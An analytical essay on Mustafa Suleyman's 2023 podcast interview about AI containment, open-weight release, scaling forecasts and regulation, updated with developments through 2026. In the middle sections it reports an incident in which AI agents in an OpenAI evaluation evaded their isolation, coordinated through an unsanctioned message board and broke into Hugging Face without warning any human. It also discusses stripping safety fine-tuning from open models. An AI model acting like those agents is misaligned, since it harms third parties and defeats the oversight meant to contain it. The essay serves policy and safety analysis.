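# Mustafa Suleyman's 2023 interview on containment, open source and AI regulation

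## The interview and what Suleyman meant by containment

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In September 2023 he was running a newer company, Inflection AI, and promoting *The Coming Wave* (2023), a book he wrote with Michael Bhaskar about how societies might keep control of AI and synthetic biology. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers aimed at large global problems, released an hour-long interview with him on 1 September as episode 162 of its podcast. He and Rob Wiblin, the non-profit's head of research, discussed containing AI, the public release of powerful models and the duties that the law should place on AI companies.

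The interview did not appear on the Dwarkesh Podcast, which also interviews leading figures in AI. That podcast's 2023 listing has no episode with Suleyman, but it does include one with Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, so the two interviews are easy to confuse.

Suleyman came to AI from social policy. He left Oxford to help start a telephone helpline for young Muslims, worked on human rights for the Mayor of London, and founded DeepMind with Legg and Demis Hassabis in 2010. He led its applied work until 2019, took a policy job at Google's parent company, and left in 2022 to start Inflection with LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Inflection had about 40 employees and over a billion dollars of investment, and was building one of the world's largest supercomputers. Its product was Pi, a chatbot for conversation, emotional support and everyday advice.

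The interview uses several technical terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at the time. Developers train it by adjusting billions of numerical parameters, or weights. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) this takes. Developers then fine-tune the model, training it further to shape how it behaves, including what it refuses to do. If they publish the finished weights, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download, run and modify it. In 2023 most people called this "open source".

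### Ten steps

In their glossary, Suleyman and Bhaskar define containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". The definition covers a whole technology as it moves through a society, not just a single machine. It includes who has the technology, what they do with it, and whether anyone could still stop it. The "containment problem" is the tendency of technologies to spread widely and to have effects that nobody can predict or control.

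The book ends with a ten-part agenda:

1. A large programme of technical safety research, on the model of the Apollo moon landings.
2. Audits that let outsiders check what a system can do and whether its safeguards work.
3. Choke points in the supply of hardware, which governments can use to slow development.
4. Critics who help to build the technology instead of only commenting on it.
5. Companies that answer to purposes other than profit.
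6. Governments that understand AI well enough to regulate it.
7. International treaties.
8. A culture in which developers admit failures and share them.
9. Public movements that demand control.
10. A "narrow path" between openness and closure, which societies must keep to indefinitely.

Audits come early because other measures depend on them. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024) note in their review that Suleyman thinks it will be hard to make safety measures work if nobody can verify them. For example, a rule against models that coach people in making weapons does little unless someone outside the company can test for the coaching.

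Choke points exist because a handful of firms make the most advanced chips. Suleyman and Wiblin discussed a current example, the export controls that the United States had placed on chips for China the year before. Chinese firms could still buy the H800, a weaker version of Nvidia's leading H100. Suleyman guessed that this slowed them by 30 to 50 per cent, since they could make up much of the difference by buying more chips. He expected that denying them the next generation entirely would slow them much more. Both restrictions cause delay, which is the purpose of choke points in the book, because it gives researchers and regulators time to catch up.

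### Why spread is the danger

The agenda is based partly on Suleyman and Bhaskar's view that almost every foundational technology, from ploughs to phones, has become cheaper and easier to use and then spread widely. In the interview, Suleyman applied this to language models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, and three years later developers were getting similar abilities from models with 1.5 or 2 billion. Training one of these could still be expensive, he said, but running it cost far less, so many more people could use it.

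He then argued that AI will give small groups, and perhaps individuals, the powers of organisations or even states. He compared this to social media, which gave anyone the reach of a newspaper without the licence or accountability that publishers used to have. AI would expand people's ability to act, as social media had expanded their ability to speak to the public. He had proposed measuring this with a "Modern Turing Test", in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million by running an online business. He thought a system could plausibly pass within two years, with minor human oversight for tasks such as registering the company and managing the bank account.

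Suleyman thinks states cannot absorb such a change. Citizens give the state a monopoly on force and expect order and public services in return, a deal Suleyman and Bhaskar call the grand bargain. If many small groups can do harm on the scale of a state, governments can no longer keep their side of the bargain. Ordinary regulation will not be enough because, as SuperSummary's study guide summarizes the book's point, regulators move too slowly for the technology. He therefore argues that society has to limit the technology's spread.

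History strongly supports the claim that technologies spread, which makes the conclusion harder to defend. Suleyman and Bhaskar title their first chapter "Containment Is Not Possible" and their thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible", but needing containment is not evidence that anyone can achieve it. According to the paraphrase in P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, they concede in the book that past attempts to hold technologies back failed in the long run. Somebody had compared Suleyman's position on open release to stopping rain by catching it in your hands, and he told Wiblin that this rebuttal was "absolutely spot on" but insisted that the conversation had to happen anyway. The most defensible version of the conclusion is therefore only that a few years' delay is worth having if people use the time well.

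The claim about states is the weakest. Social media did weaken the gatekeepers, but states survived it, and governments can use AI too. The threat to states depends largely on whether attackers gain more from a new capability than defenders do, and on how long defenders have to prepare. Both probably differ between threats such as fraud and engineered pathogens.

Suleyman also fears the opposite outcome, telling Wiblin that centralised power poses an "equally bad" threat of authoritarianism and abuse by whoever holds it. Some parts of containment can reduce one danger without adding to the other. Safety research, shared reports of failures and independent audits do not put AI into fewer hands, but choke points and limits on access work by leaving it with a few companies and governments. Such restrictions make the world safer only if somebody can check the people who keep the technology.

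Suleyman had tried to build such a check and failed. By his own account, he and colleagues spent two years preparing an outside ethics board for Google, with nine independent members and no legal power to block anything. Critics objected to one member, Kay Coles James of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over remarks about gay and transgender people. Other members resigned, and the board collapsed within a week. Google's parent company then grew hesitant about a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company", with a legal duty to consider everyone its work affected. When Wiblin asked what smaller step might be realistic, Suleyman said he was "really stuck".

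Reviewers of the book have mostly been kind to the agenda. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in their box* calls the ten steps "generally sensible" and accepts Suleyman's view that halting progress or letting it run would be worse. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticize the thesis much more harshly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay about policies against the spread of AI in general. They argue that such policies are close to unenforceable, because the knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper. They also argue that the policies make society more brittle, because if everyone depends on a few tightly held models, one flaw or breach affects everyone at once. They would focus instead on resilience by strengthening the places that attackers target, such as with email filters against phishing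 or better security in commonly hacked software.

This is a real alternative to Suleyman's programme, and it avoids the problem of centralised power. It also depends on change being slow, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. If dangerous capabilities reach many people within two or three years, defenders may not be ready, and delaying their spread looks attractive again. So the two sides disagree about speed at least as much as about the merits of openness.

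### Misuse now, autonomy later

Suleyman thought an AI system might soon run a profitable business, yet he had also said that nobody would need to slow AI development down for perhaps ten years. Wiblin began with this apparent contradiction, asking how a system could be that capable and not yet dangerous.

Suleyman distinguished two dangers in his answer. The first is people misusing a model to do harm, which he considered urgent. The second is a model that acts autonomously and resists human control. Researchers call the underlying fault misalignment, meaning that the model pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. He saw no evidence that such a model was close. By "ten years" he meant roughly the medium term, and he added that a nontrivial chance of an existential threat within a decade was itself a serious risk.

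He also named two design choices that could bring the date forward. One was building models to operate autonomously by default, setting their own goals and using any tools without oversight. The other was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves or help to build more capable successors. He said Inflection was working on neither. Wiblin replied that plenty of other people were trying hard to build autonomous agents, and asked what would hold them back for ten years. Suleyman's answer was muddled, but he seemed to allow that agents might arrive earlier. He said they would not necessarily pose an existential threat, but would be the start of a path towards one.

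The division also served a political purpose. In years of trying to interest officials in AI risk, Suleyman had found that national security people listened when he talked about hostile states and terrorists, but that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, put them off. He called the community's obsession with superintelligence a "seismic distraction", and complained that people who had barely heard of artificial general intelligence knew all about the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI with a trivial goal consumes the world to achieve it. Wiblin suggested that the past year's progress had made such ideas easier to take seriously, and Suleyman agreed.

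Near the end, Wiblin returned to the timetable. He asked whether people should be working on misalignment now even if it would not matter for ten years, since ten years is not long for a problem that may be very hard to solve. Suleyman agreed at once. He said he had been speaking about tactics in public debate, and that misalignment was "a super critical issue" that needed ten times as many people. After this answer, the division still works as advice on how to talk to a minister, but it is much less useful as a guide to what researchers should work on.

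An incident in July 2026 put more pressure on the timetable. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation with thousands of AI agents, models that use tools and carry out long tasks with little supervision. It meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but many of them began to communicate through an unsanctioned message board, and over several days they coordinated a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its own people and a contractor from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, to spend six days at OpenAI.

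*The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer based largely on METR's findings, counts 1,206 agents involved in some way and about 700 whose transcripts show evidence of taking part in the attack. In at least twenty transcripts, the agent considers in its reasoning whether to join the attack or other cheating. Three include some thought of warning a human, but METR found no evidence that any agent tried to.

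No criminal directed the break-in, so it belongs on the autonomy side of Suleyman's distinction, and it happened less than three years after he had said that danger was about a decade away. Some of his forecast still holds. He was talking about mass harm, and a break-in at one company falls far short of that. He had also said that designing systems for autonomy would shorten the wait, and OpenAI had designed these systems to act on their own. But the two dangers were less separate than he had made them sound, because the hacking skill that would make a model useful to a criminal also let the agents break in without one. Limits on the spread of such systems would not have helped, since the agents were already held by one of the few companies that any restricted-access scheme would have trusted with them.

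Suleyman took the attack seriously. In an interview with Herrera (2026), *‘Now's the time’ for top labs to coordinate on safety*, he cited it as a sign of how far models had come, from struggling to write a coherent sentence to breaching other people's systems. But when Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity above 10 per cent, Suleyman called the estimate "not really a helpful frame".

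### From a technology's spread to a system's freedom

By then he had been using the word "containment" differently for some time. Suleyman now runs Microsoft AI, and Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that he would lead a new superintelligence team there. Two years earlier he had told Wiblin that Inflection was not trying to build a superintelligence. His essay announcing the team, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), has a section headed "Containment is necessary". It uses "contain" to mean "secure and control" a system that keeps getting smarter than the people in charge of it, and "align" to mean make the system care enough about humans not to harm them. He wrote that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee safety, and that the work would never end because a system that keeps improving must be contained repeatedly.

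Suleyman still worries that every laboratory, start-up and government would have to take part, and that "bad actors" and amateurs would remain a problem even then. But he now proposes a different remedy, AI that specialises in particular fields, such as medicine or clean energy, with "real restrictions on autonomy". In a post on X quoted in the news article *Microsoft AI CEO*, he put containment ahead of alignment, saying that alignment without containment amounts to "asking nicely". In the 2023 interview, he had already picked out autonomy and self-improvement as the capabilities to watch. He presented this then as a medium-term warning, and it is now central to his position.

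Microsoft turned the idea into rules in September 2026, when it published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. The 37-page draft should guide model development from 2027, according to Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026). Its central demands, according to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), are that a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways that humans can understand, and must treat any breach of the code as a failure. The last demand applies directly to cases like the Hugging Face attack, in which agents went to extreme lengths to complete a task.

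A company can adopt such a code without waiting for a treaty, a practical advantage over most of the ten steps. But the code binds only Microsoft, and Suleyman had already conceded that less safe systems may develop faster than careful ones. A deeper problem is that a rule requiring a model to accept shutdown works only if training makes the model follow it, and by Suleyman's own distinction that is alignment, not containment. Containment would be an off switch that works whether or not the model cooperates, but the agents in OpenAI's test had already found a way around the isolation meant to hold them.

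Someone outside the company would have to check both the training and the switch. Suleyman told Herrera that the leading laboratories should disclose their models' capabilities to "responsible third parties", which is close to the audits he had proposed in 2023. He also listed the obstacles to putting independent evaluators inside the companies: nobody had identified a neutral evaluator, defined the work, set a start date or settled the details with regulators.

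## Scaling at Inflection and the charge of speeding up the race

Wiblin asked Suleyman whether he was speeding up the race he wanted to slow, a question several listeners had sent to 80,000 Hours. Suleyman's book calls for ways of "buying time, slowing down". Yet he was building one of the world's largest AI computers, and within 18 months he might train a language model 10 or 100 times larger than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time.

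Suleyman denied that he was speeding up the race. He argued that training a larger chatbot is not dangerous in itself, and that the main threat to states is the spread of power, which a single company's training run does not cause. He also said that others would build these models anyway, and that a company that takes part can help shape the rules. He promised that when the industry needed to step back from autonomy and recursive self-improvement, "then I will. And we should."

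### Would the race have been slower without Inflection?

Wiblin restated Suleyman's point about chatbots: a much better GPT-4 would still be safe to train, because it could not act in the world or pursue broad goals of its own. Suleyman agreed, and for the chatbots of 2023 this was reasonable. But developers make agents from the same kind of model. They first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then apply reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers and successful actions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that this second stage teaches a model to write code and solve science problems, among other skills. Figures from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, suggest how much the second stage can add. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive versions of Claude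 Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. A company can train a large chatbot and decline to turn it into an agent, but whoever later controls the weights can still do so.

The argument about spread fits Inflection's conduct fairly well. The company did not let other developers build on its model, and Pi did not write code. But Suleyman also expected open models to follow the frontier by two or three years. If he was right, anyone who advances the frontier also brings forward the date when everybody has the same abilities. Inflection was also good at cutting costs, which he considered a main cause of spread. Inflection AI's *Inflection-2.5* (2024) reports that the model reached over 94 per cent of GPT-4's average performance with 40 per cent of the training compute. It gives few details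 of the method, so competitors probably learned less from it than they might have.

Suleyman's claim that others would build the models anyway is probably true of Inflection, which never overtook GPT-4. If it had stayed out, its chips would presumably have gone to another developer. But Wiblin had asked about speed, and Inflection could have made the models arrive sooner even if others would eventually have built them. Every laboratory can also make the same argument, and part of the pressure each one feels comes from the others acting on it.

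Wiblin asked about a middle course that he thought Anthropic was taking, which was to train powerful models to study them but avoid being the first to do so. Suleyman did not believe that Anthropic was holding back. He also did not believe OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who had recently said that the company was not training GPT-5. If he was right to distrust them, stepping back alone would have achieved little, and he would have needed a commitment that rivals could check.

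By late 2026, two of the largest laboratories were discussing common limits. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the second stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan replied by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. According to Radar Digital, he warned that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which carries its own safety risks. Suleyman had told Herrera in September that it was time for the top laboratories to coordinate. None of this is binding yet, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that the race is inevitable.

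Suleyman's case for a seat at the table is hard to judge, because he gave little evidence for it. Inflection was tiny, yet it was one of seven companies to sign voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023, and it probably would not have been invited without its computing power. But he named nothing in the commitments that Inflection had changed. He also argued that safety researchers must work "at the coalface", with the latest models, or they will always be a couple of years behind. That would be a good reason to build a frontier model if the company then did a lot of safety research. *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, a forum post from August 2023, guessed that fewer than five people there worked on safety. Suleyman said Inflection had made progress on alignment but had published none of it.

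### What 22,000 chips could train

Suleyman wanted AI companies to be open about their computing power, and he gave Inflection's figures so that people could work out what it could train. It had 6,000 H100 chips running and would have 22,000 by December 2023. He also said it was adding 1,000 to 2,000 a month, but that rate would have brought it to only about 14,000 by then. He expected Inflection's models to be 100 times larger than the current frontier within 18 months, and models in general to be 1,000 times larger within three years.

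The calculation starts with the speed of one chip. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers the chip industry, puts the peak speed of 100,000 H100s at 99 exaFLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for one another, so assume that they reach 40 per cent of their peak. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, and a run of that length on the full cluster gives:

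22,000 × (9.9 × 10¹⁴) × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 6.8 × 10²⁵ operations

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations to train. By that estimate, Inflection could have trained a model with about three times GPT-4's compute, or about 20 times if the cluster had worked on a single model for all 18 months.

An H100 can do twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, although the lower precision makes rounding errors more of a problem. If the whole run used 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the results would double to about six times GPT-4's compute in 90 days and 40 times in 18 months. To reach 100 times, the cluster would have had to run at its full theoretical 8-bit speed for all 18 months, which no real cluster can do.

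Suleyman may have meant 100 times larger than Inflection-1, the model then behind Pi, but he said "current frontier models" and did not correct Wiblin for using GPT-4 as the yardstick. Inflection-1 had used about 4 per cent of GPT-4's training compute, so a model 100 times larger would be only four times larger than GPT-4, and the full cluster could have trained it in under four months.

### How the forecasts turned out

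Inflection did not come close to either version. It trained Inflection-2 on 5,000 H100s with about 10²⁵ operations, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2* (2023). That was roughly half of GPT-4's total. In the announcement, the company said it looked forward to using all 22,000 chips and invited engineers to join "as we scale 100x from here". Inflection-2.5 followed in March 2024 at a similar size, and Suleyman left the same month.

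The rest of the industry also grew more slowly than he expected. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, except for the GPT-6 Astra figure, which comes from the *New York Times*, as cited in Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

| Model or forecast | Date | Training compute (operations) | Multiple of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| Inflection-2 | November 2023 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 0.5 |
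| Grok-3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 22 |
| Suleyman's forecast for Inflection | early 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁷ | 100 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 24 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 48 |
| Suleyman's forecast for the industry | late 2026 | 2.1 × 10²⁸ | 1,000 |

A thousandfold increase in three years means a tenfold increase every year. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, or about 125-fold over three years.

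The shortfall arose partly because developers found other ways to improve their models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI concentrated on the later stages of training and applied them to a smaller model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes how companies also spent heavily on experiments to find more efficient training methods. Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any other model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

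Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, or less than five times GPT-4's total. The LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes that this count includes reinforcement learning. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's very largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.

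Even so, the figure weakens Suleyman's assurance that a training run was not dangerous "at that scale". The cluster he was planning could have done 10²⁶ operations in about 130 days. That would have produced a better chatbot with the methods of 2023, but might have been enough for a model at or near the frontier with those of 2026. The size of a run is therefore a weaker guide to its danger than he assumed. Better methods also weaken his plan to buy time by controlling chips, since developers can now do much more with a given stock of chips. backslashN has the same worry about international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters.

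Suleyman was more cautious about training costs, and his forecast has held up better. People in the industry were talking about a single $10 billion training run, which he said was at least five years away. By September 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the most advanced models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and spending was growing 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, a cost of $500 million would grow to $10 billion by early 2029, a few months after his five years are up.

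But his forecasts of cost and size do not fit together well. Epoch AI quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's" to train, and estimates that the model took somewhat more compute than GPT-4. If Sonnet cost $30 million, a model 1,000 times larger than GPT-4 would cost about $17 billion at the same rate. Suleyman expected each new generation of chips to do two to three times as much work per dollar, which would cut the cost to between $6 billion and $9 billion. His size forecast therefore implied a run costing nearly $10 billion within three years, but he told Wiblin that $10 billion was at least five years off.

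His forecast that an AI might pass the Modern Turing Test by about 2025, by turning $100,000 into $1 million, is the hardest to score. No published trial with that much money seems to have settled the question. He expected the AI to invent a product, negotiate with a manufacturer and find a company to ship the goods. One success might owe a lot to luck, and if many systems could do it, competition would soon reduce the profits. The forecast matters more for what it implies about his promise. A system that could do all this would be acting on its own for weeks, which is close to the autonomy he said should make developers pause. He was therefore predicting that one of his warning signs might appear within two years.

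### Are larger models easier to align?

Suleyman also made a more hopeful argument for scale, telling Wiblin that alignment was one of the key abilities to emerge with each tenfold increase in compute. He said larger models were easier to constrain and capable of "extremely nuanced and precise behaviours", although people had said that models like GPT-3 would always be racist and toxic.

This argument has some merit, because a more capable model is better at understanding what its developers want, and a model that cannot follow a complicated instruction cannot obey it. But developers also got much better at fine-tuning between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of size. Suleyman's own best example, Pi, also counts against the argument. He was proud of how well Pi behaved and said that no known trick could make it break its rules, yet at that time it ran on one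 of Inflection's smaller models. He credited its behaviour to very aggressive fine-tuning and a deliberately narrow design.

By 2026 the evidence looked much less reassuring. The agents that broke into Hugging Face that July were far more capable than Pi, and hundreds of them joined an attack nobody had asked for. Kaplan cites "our uncertainties about alignment" as a reason to avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight. Suleyman himself sounds different in *A warning about ‘model welfare’* (2026), where he calls controlling something more intelligent than all of humanity "an immense challenge", greater than any that people have faced before.

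This does not prove that size makes alignment harder, either. OpenAI's agents differed from the chatbots of 2023 in training, tools and freedom to act, as well as in whatever compute went into them. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes on the same kind of data, fine-tune them in the same way and give them the same opportunities to misbehave. They would also have to separate a model's ability to do what its developers want from its tendency to break rules when that would help it finish a task, which Suleyman conflated. Polite, precise answers show the ability but are weak evidence of how the model will act when breaking a rule would help.

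### From Inflection to Microsoft

In March 2024, less than two weeks after Inflection released Inflection-2.5, Suleyman and most of the company's staff moved to Microsoft. Microsoft had already helped lead Inflection's $1.3 billion funding round, which insideHPC's *22,000 GPUs* (2023) reported alongside the plans for the cluster.

The move exposed a weakness in the promise he had made to Wiblin. Inflection stayed away from autonomy and self-improvement because Suleyman had chosen a product that did not need them, and nothing obliged his next employer to make the same choice. In 2023 he defended large training runs partly by saying Inflection was "not an AGI company". He can no longer use that defence now that he leads Microsoft's superintelligence team.

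His rule for stopping has changed as well. On 30 November 2026 he told Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it" and that in such a case "we should stop entirely" (The News International, *Microsoft executives draw a red line*, 2026). In 2023 he had offered to give up two particular capabilities when necessary and to keep training larger models in the meantime. The new rule covers the whole system and seems to shift the burden of proof, since developers would have to be able to align a system before they built it.

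Taken literally, the new rule might already stop his own team, since a year earlier he had written that nobody he had met could say how to guarantee such a system would be safe. He presumably means alignment has to be good enough, but then somebody must decide what is good enough, and a company with a product to sell will be tempted to decide in its own favour.

The older promise was narrower but would be easier to turn into a test, because outsiders can measure some of what it covers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, says that developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems, and proposes tracking how much of the research AI does. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan would combine that measure with tests of what a finished model can do and whether it can evade monitoring,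 and would give independent evaluators access to the laboratories' internal processes. A company could use such figures to announce in advance the level at which it would stop. Suleyman named no such level to Wiblin in 2023, and his reported remarks to Axios don't include one.

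## Whether frontier models should be open source

Suleyman's view of open source also depended on a danger level that he never defined. Wiblin asked him about developers who publish the weights of their models, as Meta had done that July with Llama 2, its latest language model. Suleyman thought it was good that Llama 2 was out and did not believe it had materially raised the risk of any catastrophe. He objected to "naive open source", meaning publishing everything in every new generation of frontier models. He was worried about models "two or three or maybe four orders of magnitude" beyond those of 2023, or 100 to 10,000 times larger.

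The phrase came from a tweet earlier that year, which said that naive open source, left unchecked, "will almost certainly cause catastrophe" in 20 years' time. Open-source developers responded with what he called "extreme anger". He told Wiblin that he understood the anger, because open models are cheap, anyone can experiment with them, and he stood to gain from limits on them. He also protested that he "clearly wasn't talking about today's models", which is fair, since the tweet looked 20 years ahead. But in the interview he made the danger sound much closer than that. His forecast of thousandfold growth in three years would have put models in the middle of his range by late 2026. Even GPT-6 Astra is below that range in training compute, but with better training methods a model could be dangerous well before it is 100 times larger.

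### The argument for restrictions

Both sides accept the first premise, that nobody can recall a model's weights after release. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter in favour of open models, concedes that developers can't control the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. A company that finds a flaw in a closed model can fix it or withdraw the model, but it can't do either for copies of an open model that others have already downloaded.

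Suleyman's second premise, drawn from his general account of how technologies spread, was that future models would give their users something like the power of a state. He then inferred that if everybody had such power, the result would be chaos. This inference needs more support than he gave it, because it depends on the balance between attackers and defenders and on whether a single success among thousands of attempts would be a disaster. A single success probably would be a disaster with a pathogen that spreads by itself, but not with email fraud, because each fraud harms a limited number of people.

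Wiblin worried that if developers got used to publishing everything, they would carry on as models became more powerful, so he thought restrictions had to start immediately, before that happened. Suleyman called this "totally correct", although he had just praised the release of Llama 2. The two views are compatible if the restriction applies only to models above some threshold. Lawmakers could then pass it early without affecting any existing model, though somebody would have to decide where the threshold lies.

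### What a release adds

Suleyman did offer a test that could help. He said that people should ask what new risk a release creates, given what anyone can already find on the open web:

added risk = risk with the model available − risk without it

Suleyman's example was biological and chemical weapons. Much of the relevant knowledge is already online, so a model that only repeats it adds little. He saw a greater danger in a model that coaches a novice, including on where to get equipment and what to do when something goes wrong in the laboratory. To test for that danger, an experiment could give one group of novices the web and another group the web and the model, set both a harmless laboratory task similar in difficulty to making a weapon, and compare how many succeed. Quizzing the model on facts about pathogens would not settle the matter, because it would not measure how much the model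 helps a novice with laboratory work.

Wiblin thought that the models of 2023 were no real help with a bioweapon, but that models might make a substantial difference in 10 or 15 years. If he is right, Llama 2 passes the test, but a later model could fail it even if the information on the web stayed the same.

One difficulty is that each release changes the baseline. Once Llama 2 is out, it becomes part of what people already have, and the next model is judged only by what it adds. If ten releases each raise the risk by 10 per cent over the one before, each increase looks minor, but the risk ends up about 2.6 times what it was. A developer can also truthfully say that its own release changes little because a rival's open model is nearly as good. Regulators could instead compare every model with a fixed baseline, such as the 2023 web. That would show how much danger open release had added in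 total, but not whether blocking the next model would reduce it.

Meta had not settled on a threshold either. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, whether he would open-source a model that had cost $10 billion. Zuckerberg said he would, as long as doing so helped Meta. When Patel asked what new ability would make him withhold a model, Zuckerberg said that was hard to answer in the abstract.

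### Whether safeguards survive release

Wiblin began by saying that anyone with a model's weights could trivially remove the fine-tuning that makes it refuse criminal requests. Suleyman replied that this was "pretty hard" and took significant expertise, and Wiblin conceded too easily that he had overstated the point. Researchers have since found that safety fine-tuning in open models is fragile and that people can remove it cheaply.

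Suleyman's other claim about safeguards has held up better. He said that developers could leave dangerous knowledge out of a model's training data, and that other people would then struggle to put it back, though he was "not 100% sure". Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and, for some of them, filtered text related to biological threats out of the data. The filter sent documents containing suspicious terms to a classifier, which determined whether they were really about biological threats.

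O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the filtered models on text about biological threats. The models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, or fragments of words. That was more than ten times as much training as models with existing safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, could withstand. They saw no loss of ability on unrelated tasks.

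They also found a serious limit to filtering: a filtered model could still use dangerous information if somebody put it in the prompt or a search tool supplied it. This is a problem for Suleyman, who reassured Wiblin both that developers could remove the knowledge and that it was "already available all over the web". If it is, an agent with a browser can look up what the filter removed and use it to coach its user. Filtering should still help when the information is hard to find, or when a model needs background knowledge to understand it.

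The result may not carry over to other dangers, or to larger models. Hacking knowledge is harder to filter out than biology, because what a model needs to know to find and exploit a software flaw is largely what a good programmer needs to know to fix it. A developer could not remove that knowledge without making the model much worse at writing code. A model with 6.9 billion parameters is also small, and a much more capable one might work out some of what its developers had removed.

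### How far behind open models are

Suleyman expected open models to stay two to three years behind the frontier for at least five years. That gap would have given governments and defenders time to study a dangerous ability in a closed model before everyone had it.

The gap turned out to be much smaller. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In June 2026 Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a book about DeepMind, said in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast interview *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that Chinese developers were eight months behind the American frontier. He gave no measurement to support this. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Mallaby was comparing countries and Epoch AI was comparing open and closed models. But even the 15 months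 Mallaby allowed for the sake of argument is well short of two years.

Mallaby was worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model whose ability to carry out cyberattacks had alarmed the American government that April. He expected a Chinese laboratory to match it and then publish the weights, which would give the same ability to "every criminal organization in the world". If that took eight months, it would happen around the end of 2026, and if it took 15, around July 2027. Suleyman's forecast would have put it in 2028 or 2029.

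These estimates may overstate how capable open models are, because developers can tune a model to do well on popular benchmarks. Open models are probably catching up partly through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Suleyman told Semafor that distillation often leads to a dead end, since it leaves a model stuffed with "somebody else's knowledge". He may be right that nobody can take the lead this way, but a model can be dangerous without leading, and a close copy of last year's frontier models would be enough to defeat his plan to buy time.

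### The case for openness

The companies behind the open letter reply that closed models are also dangerous, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. Like Narayanan and Kapoor, the companies warn against depending on a few tightly held models. Suleyman can hardly dismiss this warning, since he considers centralised power as dangerous as proliferation. It is a good reason not to ban open models in general, but a weaker reason to publish the most dangerous ones. An open release immediately gives criminals the weights, which is the worst result of a breach.

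The signatories also compare open models with open-source software, which many people inspect and improve. The comparison works well for finding problems, because outside researchers can probe and retrain an open model in ways that a company's chat window does not allow. It works less well for fixing them. Users of open-source software can protect themselves from a flaw by installing the repaired version, but releasing a repaired model does not stop a criminal from using the old one.

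Their third argument is that defenders need models as good as the attackers'. This is convincing in cybersecurity, particularly for small organisations that no laboratory would give early access. But CyberScoop reports that security experts warn low-level criminals, who used to lack the skill for serious attacks, would be among the biggest beneficiaries. A company that keeps a model closed can also let defenders use it first, whereas an open release reaches attackers at the same time. Defenders are worse off in biology, because making and distributing a vaccine takes longer than patching a program.

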